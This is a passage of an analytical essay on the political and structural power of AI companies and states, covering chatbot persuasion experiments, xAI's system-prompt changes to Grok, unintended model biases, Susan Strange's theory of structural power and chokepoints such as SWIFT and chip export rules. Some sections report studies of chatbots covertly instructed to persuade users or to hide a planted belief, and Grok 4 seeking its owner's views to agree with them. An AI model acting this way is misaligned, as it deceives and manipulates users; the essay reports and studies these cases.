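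Repetition did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive either. Weekly surveys showed no growing effect, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments but did not change their minds any more than others did. Trust could still build over a longer period. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people became slightly more willing to take a chatbot's advice from one session to the next.

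This is the best evidence against the idea that a company could quietly change its users' beliefs, but the study tested a fairly gentle attempt. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, told it to avoid arousing suspicion, and did not train it to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study. However, the researchers chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which should have made persuasion easier.

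The same chatbot was more persuasive when users were already discussing the subject. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to it about social media and gave some of them a version instructed to be positive. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A company may therefore have the most influence on subjects people already ask its chatbot about. People seldom ask about elections, however. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its Claude models in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Politics, policy and social issues together made up nearly 6 per cent.

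A very small effect could still decide a close election. Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". But changing the result of one election is a much weaker form of power than getting people to accept their place in society, as in Lukes's third face of power.

### How Grok's answers moved

In the experiments, researchers decided which way the AI would lean. The best-documented case of an owner doing so is that of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into its answers. Heise online reported that users noticed because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. According to Engadget, the company promised to publish its system prompts from then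 on.

That promise made the next change easier to trace. In July 2025, users complained that Grok had moved to the right, and Fortune (2025) linked the complaints to a new system prompt. NBC News quoted the prompt, which told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Decoder explains that The New York Times then used xAI's old system prompts to recreate earlier versions of Grok and asked them 41 political questions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, according to FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The Decoder adds that changes often followed Musk's complaints, and Digital Watch reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral.

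So an owner can change a chatbot's politics within days, though not very precisely. Outsiders found out partly because the first attempt was clumsy and partly because xAI had agreed to publish its prompts. A company that altered a model's training instead would leave no such record. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers about abortion changed between a version from February 2026 and one from July. Nobody outside xAI could tell whether the company had intended the change, and the older version was no longer available to test again.

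Leading states can also influence chatbots by regulating the companies that make them. The journalist and scholar Courtney Radsch (2026) writes in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* that the Chinese company DeepSeek aligns its model's answers with Communist Party policy because Chinese law requires it. This is closer to the censorship Lukes discussed than the Grok case is, because a state can impose the same rule on every domestic supplier.

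AI partly meets the condition that the change in belief favours whoever controls the system. Owners and governments can steer its answers, and experiments show that steered answers can change people's opinions. But the Times, which tested Grok's answers, did not measure whether users came to agree with Musk.

### Noticing the influence and avoiding it

Some users notice when a chatbot has an agenda. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Suspicion can weaken persuasion, as the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants were harder to persuade after reading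 the chatbot's actual instructions, while a simple label had little effect. But participants in Lin's experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still succeeded, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Political bias is often hard to detect from a single answer. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes "covert political bias", such as a model adding caveats to one side's arguments but not to the other's. Each answer may look reasonable alone. Readers of an AI-written encyclopedia face the same difficulty. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives an example from xAI's Grokipedia, which introduces the governor who signed an Ohio abortion law as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia reports only that he signed it. Someone who reads only one of them has no reason to suspect that the wording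 is slanted.

Auditors can find what individual users miss, because they can compare many answers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a test on models secretly instructed to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it. The researchers could reliably detect the difference by asking general political questions and comparing the answers statistically. Such audits give the public some protection if auditors have access to the model and someone acts on what they find.

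People can also avoid a biased chatbot by using another one. That gets harder when the assistant is built into a phone, browser or word processor. Radsch argues that companies build AI into such products to keep customers from leaving, but she does not measure how many people are stuck. Writing assistants largely meet the condition that people do not notice the influence, and chatbots partly meet it. These experiments did not test whether people could easily avoid the influence.

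### Biases that nobody intended

A chatbot may favour one side even if its developer never asked it to. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked models from xAI and OpenAI to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American election races, without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok named the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97 per cent. OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's (2026) summary of TechCrunch's coverage.

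Answers in ordinary accounts were much less blunt. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users put questions to their own accounts shortly before the November election. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. When ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party. This lean may reinforce what people already think, but it does not obviously help OpenAI.

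A model's bias can also benefit its owner by accident. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject to agree with the company. xAI described this as a problem and changed the system prompt.

Lukes would probably count such a bias as an exercise of power if it changed what users believed, because xAI could have discovered it by asking Grok 4 opinion questions before release. The case is stronger if a developer leaves a bias in place after outsiders have published it. A bias that no reasonable test would have revealed would not count.

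It is less clear whether a bias counts as power if it changes users' beliefs but brings them no closer to anything the developer wants. The developer has influenced them without securing their compliance. Lukes could reply that the developer still has power in reserve, because it could redirect the bias at any time.

The most worrying possibility is a bias that all the leading models share. Convovo's result was easy to spot because Grok and GPT gave different answers, and a voter who consulted both would have seen both. If every model described reliance on a few AI suppliers as inevitable, users might stop looking for alternatives, even if no company planned it. Testing one company at a time could miss the effect, so researchers would have to compare chatbot users with people who avoid chatbots. A Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead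 voters* (McQue, 2026) found that about half of adults in the United States use chatbots, so the comparison is still possible there. But the two groups probably differ in other ways, so an experiment that assigned people to use a chatbot or go without would give better evidence.

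## Where does structural power come from?

An AI company can have power over people without changing their opinions. Doctors may distrust a supplier's model, but if their hospital has rebuilt its records around that model, they still have to work on the supplier's terms. Susan Strange, a professor at the London School of Economics, tried to explain where this kind of power comes from.

In the 1970s and 1980s, many American scholars argued that the United States had lost its dominant position and that this had made the world economy unstable. Strange (1988), in *States and Markets*, replied that they were looking at the wrong kind of power.

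### Relational and structural power

Strange uses "relational power" for roughly what Dahl's formula measures, one party changing what another does. Germany had this power over Sweden in 1940, when it made the Swedes let German troops cross their neutral territory. Structural power can lie in rules as ordinary as those for trading grain. American grain markets let traders protect themselves against price changes by buying futures, which are contracts to trade later at a price fixed now. Even the Soviet Union accepted this way of doing business when it bought grain.

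In another of Strange's examples, a man may have power over a woman because he can knock her down. But if society gives him higher status, more legal rights and control of the family's money, he doesn't need to threaten her.

She thought this distinction more useful than the usual one between political and economic power, because those two depend on each other. A company that sells AI models relies on courts to enforce its contracts, and a government that wants AI for its army relies on companies to build it.

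### The pyramid

Strange identified four sources of structural power, which she called structures:

- **Security:** the ability to protect people from violence, or to threaten them with it
- **Production:** the ability to decide what people make, how they make it and on what terms
- **Credit:** the ability to create credit and decide who receives it
- **Knowledge:** the ability to decide who has access to knowledge that others want, including control of the channels that carry it

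Strange thought the same four sources operated in a family or a remote village. She pictured them as the four faces of a transparent pyramid balanced on one of its points. Each face touches the other three and helps to hold them up, and none is always the foundation. Marxists, by contrast, treated production as the foundation of all power, while the realist school of international relations thought it was military force. Strange accepted that force prevails in the last resort, but pointed out that few decisions reach that point.

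Her account of American power in 1948 shows why she wanted all four. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but these could not restart Europe's factories. It could also supply food and machinery and lend dollars that everyone would accept. Many people abroad also believed that it intended to build a better world for others as well as itself. Together these gave it far more power over the countries that received Marshall Aid, its programme for rebuilding Europe, than its weapons alone could have.

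In all four structures, the holder of power can change the choices open to other people "without apparently putting pressure directly on them". The holder can give them opportunities they would not have had, or attach costs and risks to some of their options. Strange compared this to parents who promise their son a bicycle if he studies hard. He can still go out to play, but studying has become more attractive.

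The bicycle is a slightly awkward example of structural power, because a reward for one particular act is an inducement. The parents' structural power comes from their control of the family budget, which leaves the boy few other ways to get a bicycle.

### Why the oil states kept the oil companies

Strange had a better example in oil. In the 1950s and 1960s, the big oil companies knew how to find oil and sell it. Governments with oil under their land granted them concessions in exchange for royalties. Any of these governments could have turned down the money or expelled the companies, but the royalties were so large compared with their other income that most could not afford to.

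Suppose a government receives $80 million a year in royalties and $20 million from all other sources. If it expels the companies and cannot sell the oil itself, it has to run the country on a fifth of its former income. The companies don't need to threaten the government, because it can work out this loss itself.

Strange cited Iran in 1951, and later Indonesia, as evidence of how much a country could lose by expelling foreign companies. But Iran's case mixes structural power with direct coercion. After it nationalised its oil industry, a boycott cut off most of its exports, and in 1953 Britain and the United States helped to overthrow its prime minister. Other governments may have feared a coup as well as a loss of revenue.

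The producing states later grew stronger because they learned how the oil business worked and used their royalties to build up their finances. Suppose the government in the example could now earn $130 million a year by selling the oil itself, but only after two years of disruption. Its knowledge of the business makes the eventual gain possible. Its savings, which came from the same royalties that had made it dependent, keep the country running until then.

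Strange called this only a "partial challenge" to the companies. She also thought that rapidly growing demand and the producing states' unexpected determination had exposed weaknesses in the bargains that held the industry together. One of these bargains was an agreement between the seven largest companies to control the market. In another, the American government taxed them lightly as long as they kept investing in exploration. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the price of oil quadrupled almost overnight.

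A country that depends on foreign AI models has less to bargain with than the oil states had. The oil companies needed access to particular land, whereas an AI company can usually serve a country from data centres elsewhere. States with cheap energy are in a better position because they can offer to host the data centres. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) recommends hosting as a source of bargaining power and expects it to build some local technical skill. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a host that seized a data centre would soon need its suppliers again.

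### AI and security

Strange would find out who has power in the security structure by asking who protects whom, against what threat and in return for what. Ereli notes that military planning now relies on AI for intelligence and autonomous systems, so leading states can offer their allies protection that depends on it. A state that provides such protection can expect a say in other matters. Ereli describes agreements that followed President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, in which access to American AI chips came with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. A Gulf government would have found it hard to get the chips alone.

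Leading AI companies have a narrower kind of power over security. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it. The company affects who is safe by choosing who gets the model first. But it does not command an army and relies on a state to protect its own buildings and staff.

Strange observed that people who feel more threatened will pay more for protection and accept a greater risk that their protector becomes a danger to them. AI companies that sell defences against cyberattacks can therefore gain from a threat that their own industry helped to create.

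### AI and work

A new technology does not determine how people will work with it. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, uses Strange's theory to ask what the AI industry produces, how organisations use its products, who finances the industry and under what rules. He points out that one system can support a professional's judgement or replace easily automated work. A hospital could use its model to check radiologists' readings or to employ fewer radiologists. Its choice depends partly on its budget, its staff's bargaining power and the law.

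Employers and governments hold much of the power over work, and the leading AI companies share it because they decide which tasks their models can do and what to charge for them. If a model makes reading scans much cheaper, a hospital that prefers its old way of working may struggle to justify the expense. The AI company has made it relatively more expensive for the hospital to keep all its staff, without telling it to dismiss anyone.

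Herrera also compares two countries that use AI actively without controlling its foundations. Spain has European funding, public supercomputers and strong regulation, and Chile has one of the most developed AI policies in Latin America, but both depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, cloud computing and frontier models. A high rate of AI use is therefore poor evidence that a country has power over AI, and may even be a sign of dependence. Herrera uses the two countries only as illustrations and does not measure how far this dependence has narrowed their choices.

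### AI and credit

According to Strange, many Marxists misunderstood modern finance because they assumed investors had to accumulate profits before they could invest. Banks and markets can create credit, as long as lenders are confident of being repaid. This matters for AI because companies build data centres now in the hope of earning enough from them later.

Herrera describes the process as a loop. Finance pays for infrastructure, which makes more capable models possible. Those models may raise productivity, and the expectation that they will do so attracts more finance. If customers gain less than investors had hoped, the financing may stop. Lenders and investors therefore influence which projects go ahead, which gives them structural power over AI companies, including the leading ones. Leading companies still have an advantage over smaller rivals if lenders trust them more.

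States can offer an alternative to private finance. The European Union is promoting "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for researchers, companies and public bodies. These could give more options to European developers who cannot raise enough money privately, although the centres would still need chips from elsewhere.

AI may also affect who gets credit. Ereli notes that lenders are beginning to organise credit scoring around it. If most banks in a country used the same company's model to assess borrowers, someone the model rated badly could have trouble getting a loan anywhere. The banks would still make the decisions, but the company could change many of those decisions at once by revising its model.

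### AI and knowledge

Power over knowledge often lies in the ability to withhold it. Strange illustrated this with the medieval Church, which claimed to know how people could reach heaven, kept its sacred books in Latin and violently suppressed rival religions. She saw something similar in large companies of her own time, which increasingly kept technical knowledge inside their research divisions and spent more on preventing industrial espionage.

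AI companies control access to much of the knowledge in their models. They decide who may use a model, at what price, and which questions it will not answer. Blocking instructions for making a nerve agent protects the public, but a company could use the same control to reserve its best advice for favoured customers. The company has less power if a similar open-weight model exists, because that model's developer cannot recall copies after releasing them.

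Companies can also control the new knowledge that their models help to produce. The leading laboratories have stronger models than those they offer to the public. A laboratory may hold a model back because it is still being tested, is expensive to run, or is useful for the laboratory's own research. In the meantime, its staff can use the model to make discoveries before anyone else can, and choose which discoveries to publish.

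Suppose an AI laboratory's unreleased model finds a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use. The laboratory can tell the software's maker, tell its own government, or keep quiet. The hospitals cannot object to its decision because they don't know it is making one.

A model that nobody outside the laboratory can use does not make customers dependent on it. It affects other people only when the laboratory acts on what it has learned, or when they change their plans because of what they believe the model can do. Susan Strange thought that experts have authority only if others believe their knowledge is important and that they really possess it. Outsiders who cannot test a model may underestimate it or believe exaggerated claims about it. A leading state could reduce this uncertainty by requiring laboratories to let its officials test unreleased models. The officials would then share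 some of the laboratories' power, since they would know things that other governments and the public did not.

### Is compute a fifth structure?

Ereli proposes adding compute to Strange's list as a fifth structure, because a few companies and states control the chips and data centres, and a country with good engineers and plenty of smartphones may still be unable to build a frontier model. He then offers a version he considers more precise, in which compute is the "material substrate" on which the other four structures increasingly depend. In that version, compute gives power because of what people can do with it in security, production, credit and knowledge, whereas a fifth structure would be a separate source of power.

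Strange thought classical economists should have added technology and energy to their three factors of production (land, labour and capital). Nineteenth-century industry grew where there was coal, and Italy, which had led Europe in wealth and technology in the fifteenth century, fell behind partly because it had little coal. She also observed that a modern society almost stops when the electricity fails.

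Even so, she classed energy as a secondary structure, along with trade and transport, because the four basic structures shape it. Gwynn explains the reasoning for trade in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*. What countries sell to one another depends on supply and demand, but also on their alliances, their access to credit and technology, and a network of political and commercial bargains.

Compute fits this pattern well. Making advanced chips takes rare technical knowledge and specialised factories, building data centres takes a lot of credit, and governments restrict exports for security reasons. Explaining why a country lacks compute would therefore mean considering all four structures.

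Armies, banks and laboratories increasingly need compute, but they also need electricity. If being widely needed were enough to make something a basic structure, the list would soon include water and minerals. A fifth structure could also lead researchers to count the same power twice. When a cloud company turns away a developer, it uses its control over production, and counting this again under "compute" would make the company look more powerful than it is.

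Ereli could answer that Strange's four structures also shape one another, so being shaped by other structures is not enough to make compute secondary. Strange gave no clear test for telling primary structures from secondary ones. Treating compute as an input is still better, because it explains everything Ereli wants to explain and avoids double counting. The case for a fifth structure would be stronger if someone found that controlling compute gives a power over others that does not work through security, production, credit or knowledge.

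### What the critics say

The lack of a clear test is part of a wider problem. Haggart and Germain (2025), in *Strangely inspired*, point out that Strange never defined "structure", although her whole theory depends on it. Drawing on her examples, they define a structure as a set of institutional arrangements that gives an area of activity its own logic and determines how people normally make decisions there. A single contract for medical AI would not qualify, but the market would if hospitals, suppliers and regulators had settled ways of testing, buying and paying for models.

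The political scientist Carla Norrlöf objected that Strange's categories were too vague to use in research. Haggart and Germain report that she particularly criticized Strange's classification of international currencies for not separating their political characteristics from their economic ones. Strange might have replied that this was deliberate, since she doubted that anyone could draw that line clearly. Norrlöf also complained that Strange had not explained how an advantage in one structure produces an advantage in another. This objection is more serious, because the pyramid is supposed to show that the structures support one another.

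Later work has explained some of the connections. Haggart and Germain cite the political economist Herman Mark Schwartz, who traced how the global flow of dollars gives the American government more resources, and how international rules on intellectual property favour leading American companies. A similar study of AI might trace the links from a data centre's lenders to the models trained there, and then to the terms hospitals have to accept to use them.

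A state's overall power is hard to measure. Strange criticised a book by Klaus Knorr that listed the sources of a state's strength in war, such as territory, population and weapons, because nobody could add them up to find out who had the most power. Her own theory has the same problem. If one state leads in chips and credit while another has a stronger army and better engineers, we can use her four structures to describe their advantages, but we can't use them to work out which state is more powerful overall.

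Benjamin Cohen, another political economist, argued that so many new participants had entered finance that authority over it had become diffuse and now came more from informal norms than from formal rules. He called this "leaderless diffusion". The same could happen in AI if developers copied one another's prices, refusals and safety tests until their habits became the industry's rules. Customers would have fewer choices, but it would be hard to say who had restricted them. On Lukes's account, nobody would have exercised power unless some person or organisation could have changed those habits.

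Haggart and Germain accept that authority in finance has shifted, but think Strange's approach can account for this. She never assumed that states held all the power, and she thought that who held it had to be investigated in each case. This is a fair reply to the objection that the theory requires a single ruler, but it does not help much if an investigation finds many small influences and no one who could have changed the result.

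### Rebuilding the theory around knowledge

Haggart and Germain propose a revised theory that gives knowledge a special place. They argue that Strange's category of knowledge combined two kinds of power. "Knowledge-regulation" is control over how people create, share and use knowledge. "Knowledge-legitimation" is the ability to determine what counts as valuable knowledge and who counts as an expert.

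An AI company regulates knowledge when it decides which customers may use its model. Legitimation happens when a hospital's managers trust the model's prediction over an experienced doctor's judgement because they have come to see data as more objective. Haggart and Germain use the media scholar José van Dijck's term "dataism" for the belief that data can objectively measure human behaviour. They argue that this belief gives technology companies authority in fields such as health, finance and city planning, where the companies may have little other expertise.

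The distinction is useful because one kind of power can grow while the other shrinks. A company that publishes an open-weight model gives up much of its control over who uses the model. But if the model becomes popular, more people may get used to deferring to AI, which could raise the standing of every company that makes AI.

Haggart and Germain also use legitimation to explain how the structures interact. People whom society accepts as experts can influence decisions about defence, production and credit, as well as knowledge. To study this, Haggart and Germain recommend identifying the bargains that set the rules and everyone with a stake in them, including those left out. The researcher then asks whose interests the rules serve and how they affect the other structures. In the hospital's case, the researcher would look beyond its contract to the regulator's standards and the cloud company's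 terms, and would note that patients had no part in negotiating any of them. These questions are sensible, but they only partly meet Norrlöf's demand for clear benchmarks, because two researchers could still answer them differently.

Haggart and Germain apply their approach to finance. In the late twentieth century, they argue, bodies made up mainly of state officials negotiated the rules for new financial practices. Since then, companies involved in digital payments and cryptocurrencies, such as PayPal, Meta and Binance, have written many of their own rules while governments have struggled to keep up. Haggart and Germain describe this as a roadmap for research and acknowledge that private money does not yet directly challenge central banks' authority over national currencies.

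Their claim that knowledge now matters more than the other structures is also open to question. They trace its rise partly to a 1994 agreement that made intellectual property rights enforceable around the world, which the United States had demanded as a condition of joining the World Trade Organization. But the United States could make such demands for reasons that had little to do with knowledge. In Strange's account of trade negotiations, its bargaining power came largely from its huge domestic market and the nuclear protection it gave its allies. AI laboratories also depend on more than knowledge, because even the best researchers cannot train a frontier model without chips and the money to pay for them. Strange's original pyramid, in which no structure is always more basic than the others, describes this better than a theory that puts knowledge first.

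## How does control of a chokepoint become pressure?

A chokepoint is a point in a network that others must pass through and that its controller can close. A bank can rely on a foreign payment network for decades without anyone asking for anything in return. Control of the network becomes pressure when its controller threatens to shut the bank out unless the bank or its government meets a demand.

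In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) set out to explain which governments can use chokepoints in this way. Building on Susan Strange's idea of structural power, they argued that the networks of the world economy had become concentrated, and that a few governments had learned to use them against others. Many scholars had instead expected globalisation to spread power out, since countries that traded with one another would all have something to lose.

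### How hubs form

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. A node with far more ties than the rest is a hub. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, and a messaging service becomes more useful as more people join it. Large operators also have lower costs. Once a hub exists, a rival needs more than a better product, because many users would have to switch at about the same time. The companies that create hubs usually want efficiency or profit and have no political purpose.

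A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

A government with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owner. In the period Farrell and Newman studied, the United States collected a great deal of intelligence from internet companies on its territory but rarely made them cut anyone off. It had few legal means of doing so, and successive presidents thought that an open internet served American interests. Some markets, such as oil, have no hub to control because the trade is spread across so many buyers and sellers.

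### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that the bank now called Citibank was building. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid favoring New York or London. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it.

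In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked to see SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them. SWIFT found the subpoenas hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorists' money.

The first major cut-off came in 2012. In February, the US Senate's banking committee adopted a proposal to let the government punish SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. The European Union, also worried about Iran's nuclear programme, banned this service in March, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. This gave the United States and Europe something to bargain with. Iran's foreign minister later made lifting sanctions a condition of any nuclear agreement, and the 2015 agreement restored the banks' access. It is hard to tell how much the SWIFT cut-off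 contributed, because Iran was also under other sanctions, including on its oil.

The United States left the agreement in 2018 and threatened SWIFT again. This time the European Union objected, but SWIFT still disconnected important Iranian banks, saying it did so to keep the financial system stable.

In both years Washington put pressure on Iran by first putting pressure on SWIFT, which had much less to lose by giving in.

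### The arithmetic of dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in 1962 that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends more on A the more it values what A provides, and less the more easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman had applied similar reasoning to trade in 1945. He studied how Nazi Germany drew smaller countries in south-eastern Europe into trade they could not easily replace, and argued that Germany's influence over them came from its ability to stop that trade.

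For a ministry that relies on an AI service, the calculation might look like this:

most it would concede in the first year = value of the service − (value of the best substitute − cost of switching)

Suppose the service is worth 100 a year to the ministry, net of its price. The best substitute is worth 85, and switching would cost 10. Losing the service would leave the ministry with 75 in the first year, so it would concede up to 25 to keep the service. If the substitute were worth only 40, it would concede up to 70. The ministry would pay to switch only once, so from the second year these figures fall to 15 and 60.

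These are upper limits, because the ministry might refuse on principle or doubt that the supplier would carry out its threat. If it puts the chance of a cut-off at 1 in 5, it should concede no more than 5 in the first case and 14 in the second.

A cut-off also costs the supplier money. Suppose the supplier earns 30 a year from the ministry and expects to lose another 40 from other customers who would leave in alarm. The supplier would lose 70 and the ministry only 25, so the ministry has good reason to doubt the threat. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a similar argument from Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, who told British MPs in February 2026 that if Microsoft willingly cut off its customers, "we would not have a business for very long".

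A leading state's threat to withdraw a service can be more believable than the same threat from the company that provides it, because the company bears much of the cost of carrying it out. If the supplier would be fined 200 for disobeying a government order, it will cut off the ministry even though it would otherwise keep the business. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, told Milward that the American government had "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else".

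A state can also lower the value of the substitute. A supplier can withdraw only its own service, but a government may be able to punish anyone who offers a replacement. The ministry would then have a substitute worth 40 instead of the 85 it had counted on.

### Chips in other countries' data centres

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent such chips in another country's data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route.

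The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies a lot of compute to companies with their headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022.

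The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a data centre that starts renting enough of its chips to Chinese companies needs a licence even if it had no part in the original sale. The American government has power over these data centres without owning them, because they contain American technology and their operators will want more of it.

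The bureau belongs to the Commerce Department, but it did not make the decision alone. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

The rule contains explicit threats, mostly against third parties. Data centres that already supplied a lot of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence "or face future export restrictions". The bureau also warns governments that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include restrictions on their exports to the United States, tighter chip licensing and a lower status under American export rules.

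Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling, now need a licence whoever the final customer is. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports, so a Brazilian cloud company can need a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in Brazil can get without one.

Chinese AI companies face a refusal rather than a threat, because the new rule doesn't name anything they could do to regain access. The bureau will still consider licences case by case, and data-centre owners can ask for changes to the rule until 19 January 2027. It is too early to know how the Chinese companies will respond, but earlier restrictions gave them reason to rent chips abroad and to buy Chinese ones. Farrell and Newman report that when the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers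 in 2018, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

### When a developer chooses its customers

Leading companies also turn customers away on their own initiative. Anthropic already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese companies. It applied the same policy to other countries where it does not offer its models. It asked for nothing in return. The customers it excluded had reasonable substitutes, because Chinese developers publish some of the best open-weight models.

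In 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an existing customer, Israel's defence ministry. After press reports in August that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, the company said that its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and began a review. It examined its own business records, such as accounts and emails, but not the ministry's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the reports. In September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud.

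If that is what happened, Microsoft stopped supporting the surveillance, but the surveillance may have continued. A company acting alone can seldom do more when its rivals sell something similar. A large customer may also retaliate, as the US Department of War did in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI.

### The prosecutor's email

The most disputed digital cut-off concerns Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In February 2025, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in The New York Times that the order barred American companies from providing services to Khan.

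In May, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff who said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and that it had never suspended its services to the court.

These accounts agree that Khan lost his account while the court kept its other services, but they differ over who made the decision. Satariano and Smialek report Microsoft's explanation that it had consulted the court. Milward went further in February 2026, telling the British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision. *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for a correction.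 His testimony is therefore weak evidence that the court acted freely, and whoever closed the account did so because of the American order.

Khan replaced his email quickly, but the court has found it harder to replace everything else. Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform* reports that the court chose openDesk, which comes from a company owned by the German government (Heise, *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*). European suppliers can be vulnerable too. In September 2026 the Dutch cloud and email company ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026).

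On 9 October the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court and gave it and its supporters a six-month ultimatum (Anderson, *US sanctions against the ICC*, 2026). The Finnish newspaper Demokraatti reports that the sanctions block Microsoft's services and seriously hamper the court's daily work (*Tutkijat*, 2026). But according to Sputnik, a Russian state agency relaying a Dutch newspaper's report, the Treasury on the same day issued a licence that lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software (*媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作*, 2026).

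If the licence exists, the court can keep working for now. But the Treasury can withdraw it, so the court has to plan for a cut-off that may never come.

### Which of these cases are coercion?

A threat is coercive if it would leave someone worse off than they normally would be, or worse off than they have a right to be. The October ultimatum to the ICC meets the first standard because the court had normally been able to buy software and use banks. It also meets the second if the court has a right to do its work. The American government would dispute that right, since it denies that the court has jurisdiction over Americans or Israelis. Microsoft also faced coercion in 2025, because it could be penalized for serving Khan.

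Similarly, Iran lost access that it had normally had, and could regain it by limiting its nuclear programme. This can be coercion even if Iran had broken its obligations and the penalty was justified.

Under the chip rule, refusing to sell chips to a Chinese company is structural power rather than coercion if nobody is asking the company to do anything, though the refusal may harm it more than a threat would. The warning to other governments is coercive by the ordinary standard, because they must police their data centres or lose trade they already have.

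For data centres that already had Chinese customers, the answer depends on whether those arrangements were legal, which is unsettled. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about their legal status "contestable". If the arrangements were legal, the bureau is threatening to punish owners for continuing a legitimate business. If they were already illegal, giving the owners 90 days to apply for a licence looks more like leniency.

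The companies' own decisions are harder to describe as coercion. Anthropic refused to do business with certain buyers and made no demand of them. Microsoft enforced terms that the defence ministry had accepted, which did not allow it to use the cloud for mass surveillance. If a company rewrote its terms to extract a concession from a dependent customer, that would be easier to describe as coercion.

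### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

After a government closes a chokepoint, everyone else who depends on it has a reason to look for another route. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. In 2014, when Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, President Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". After the United States threatened SWIFT again in 2018, Germany's foreign minister called for European payment channels that Washington could not control.

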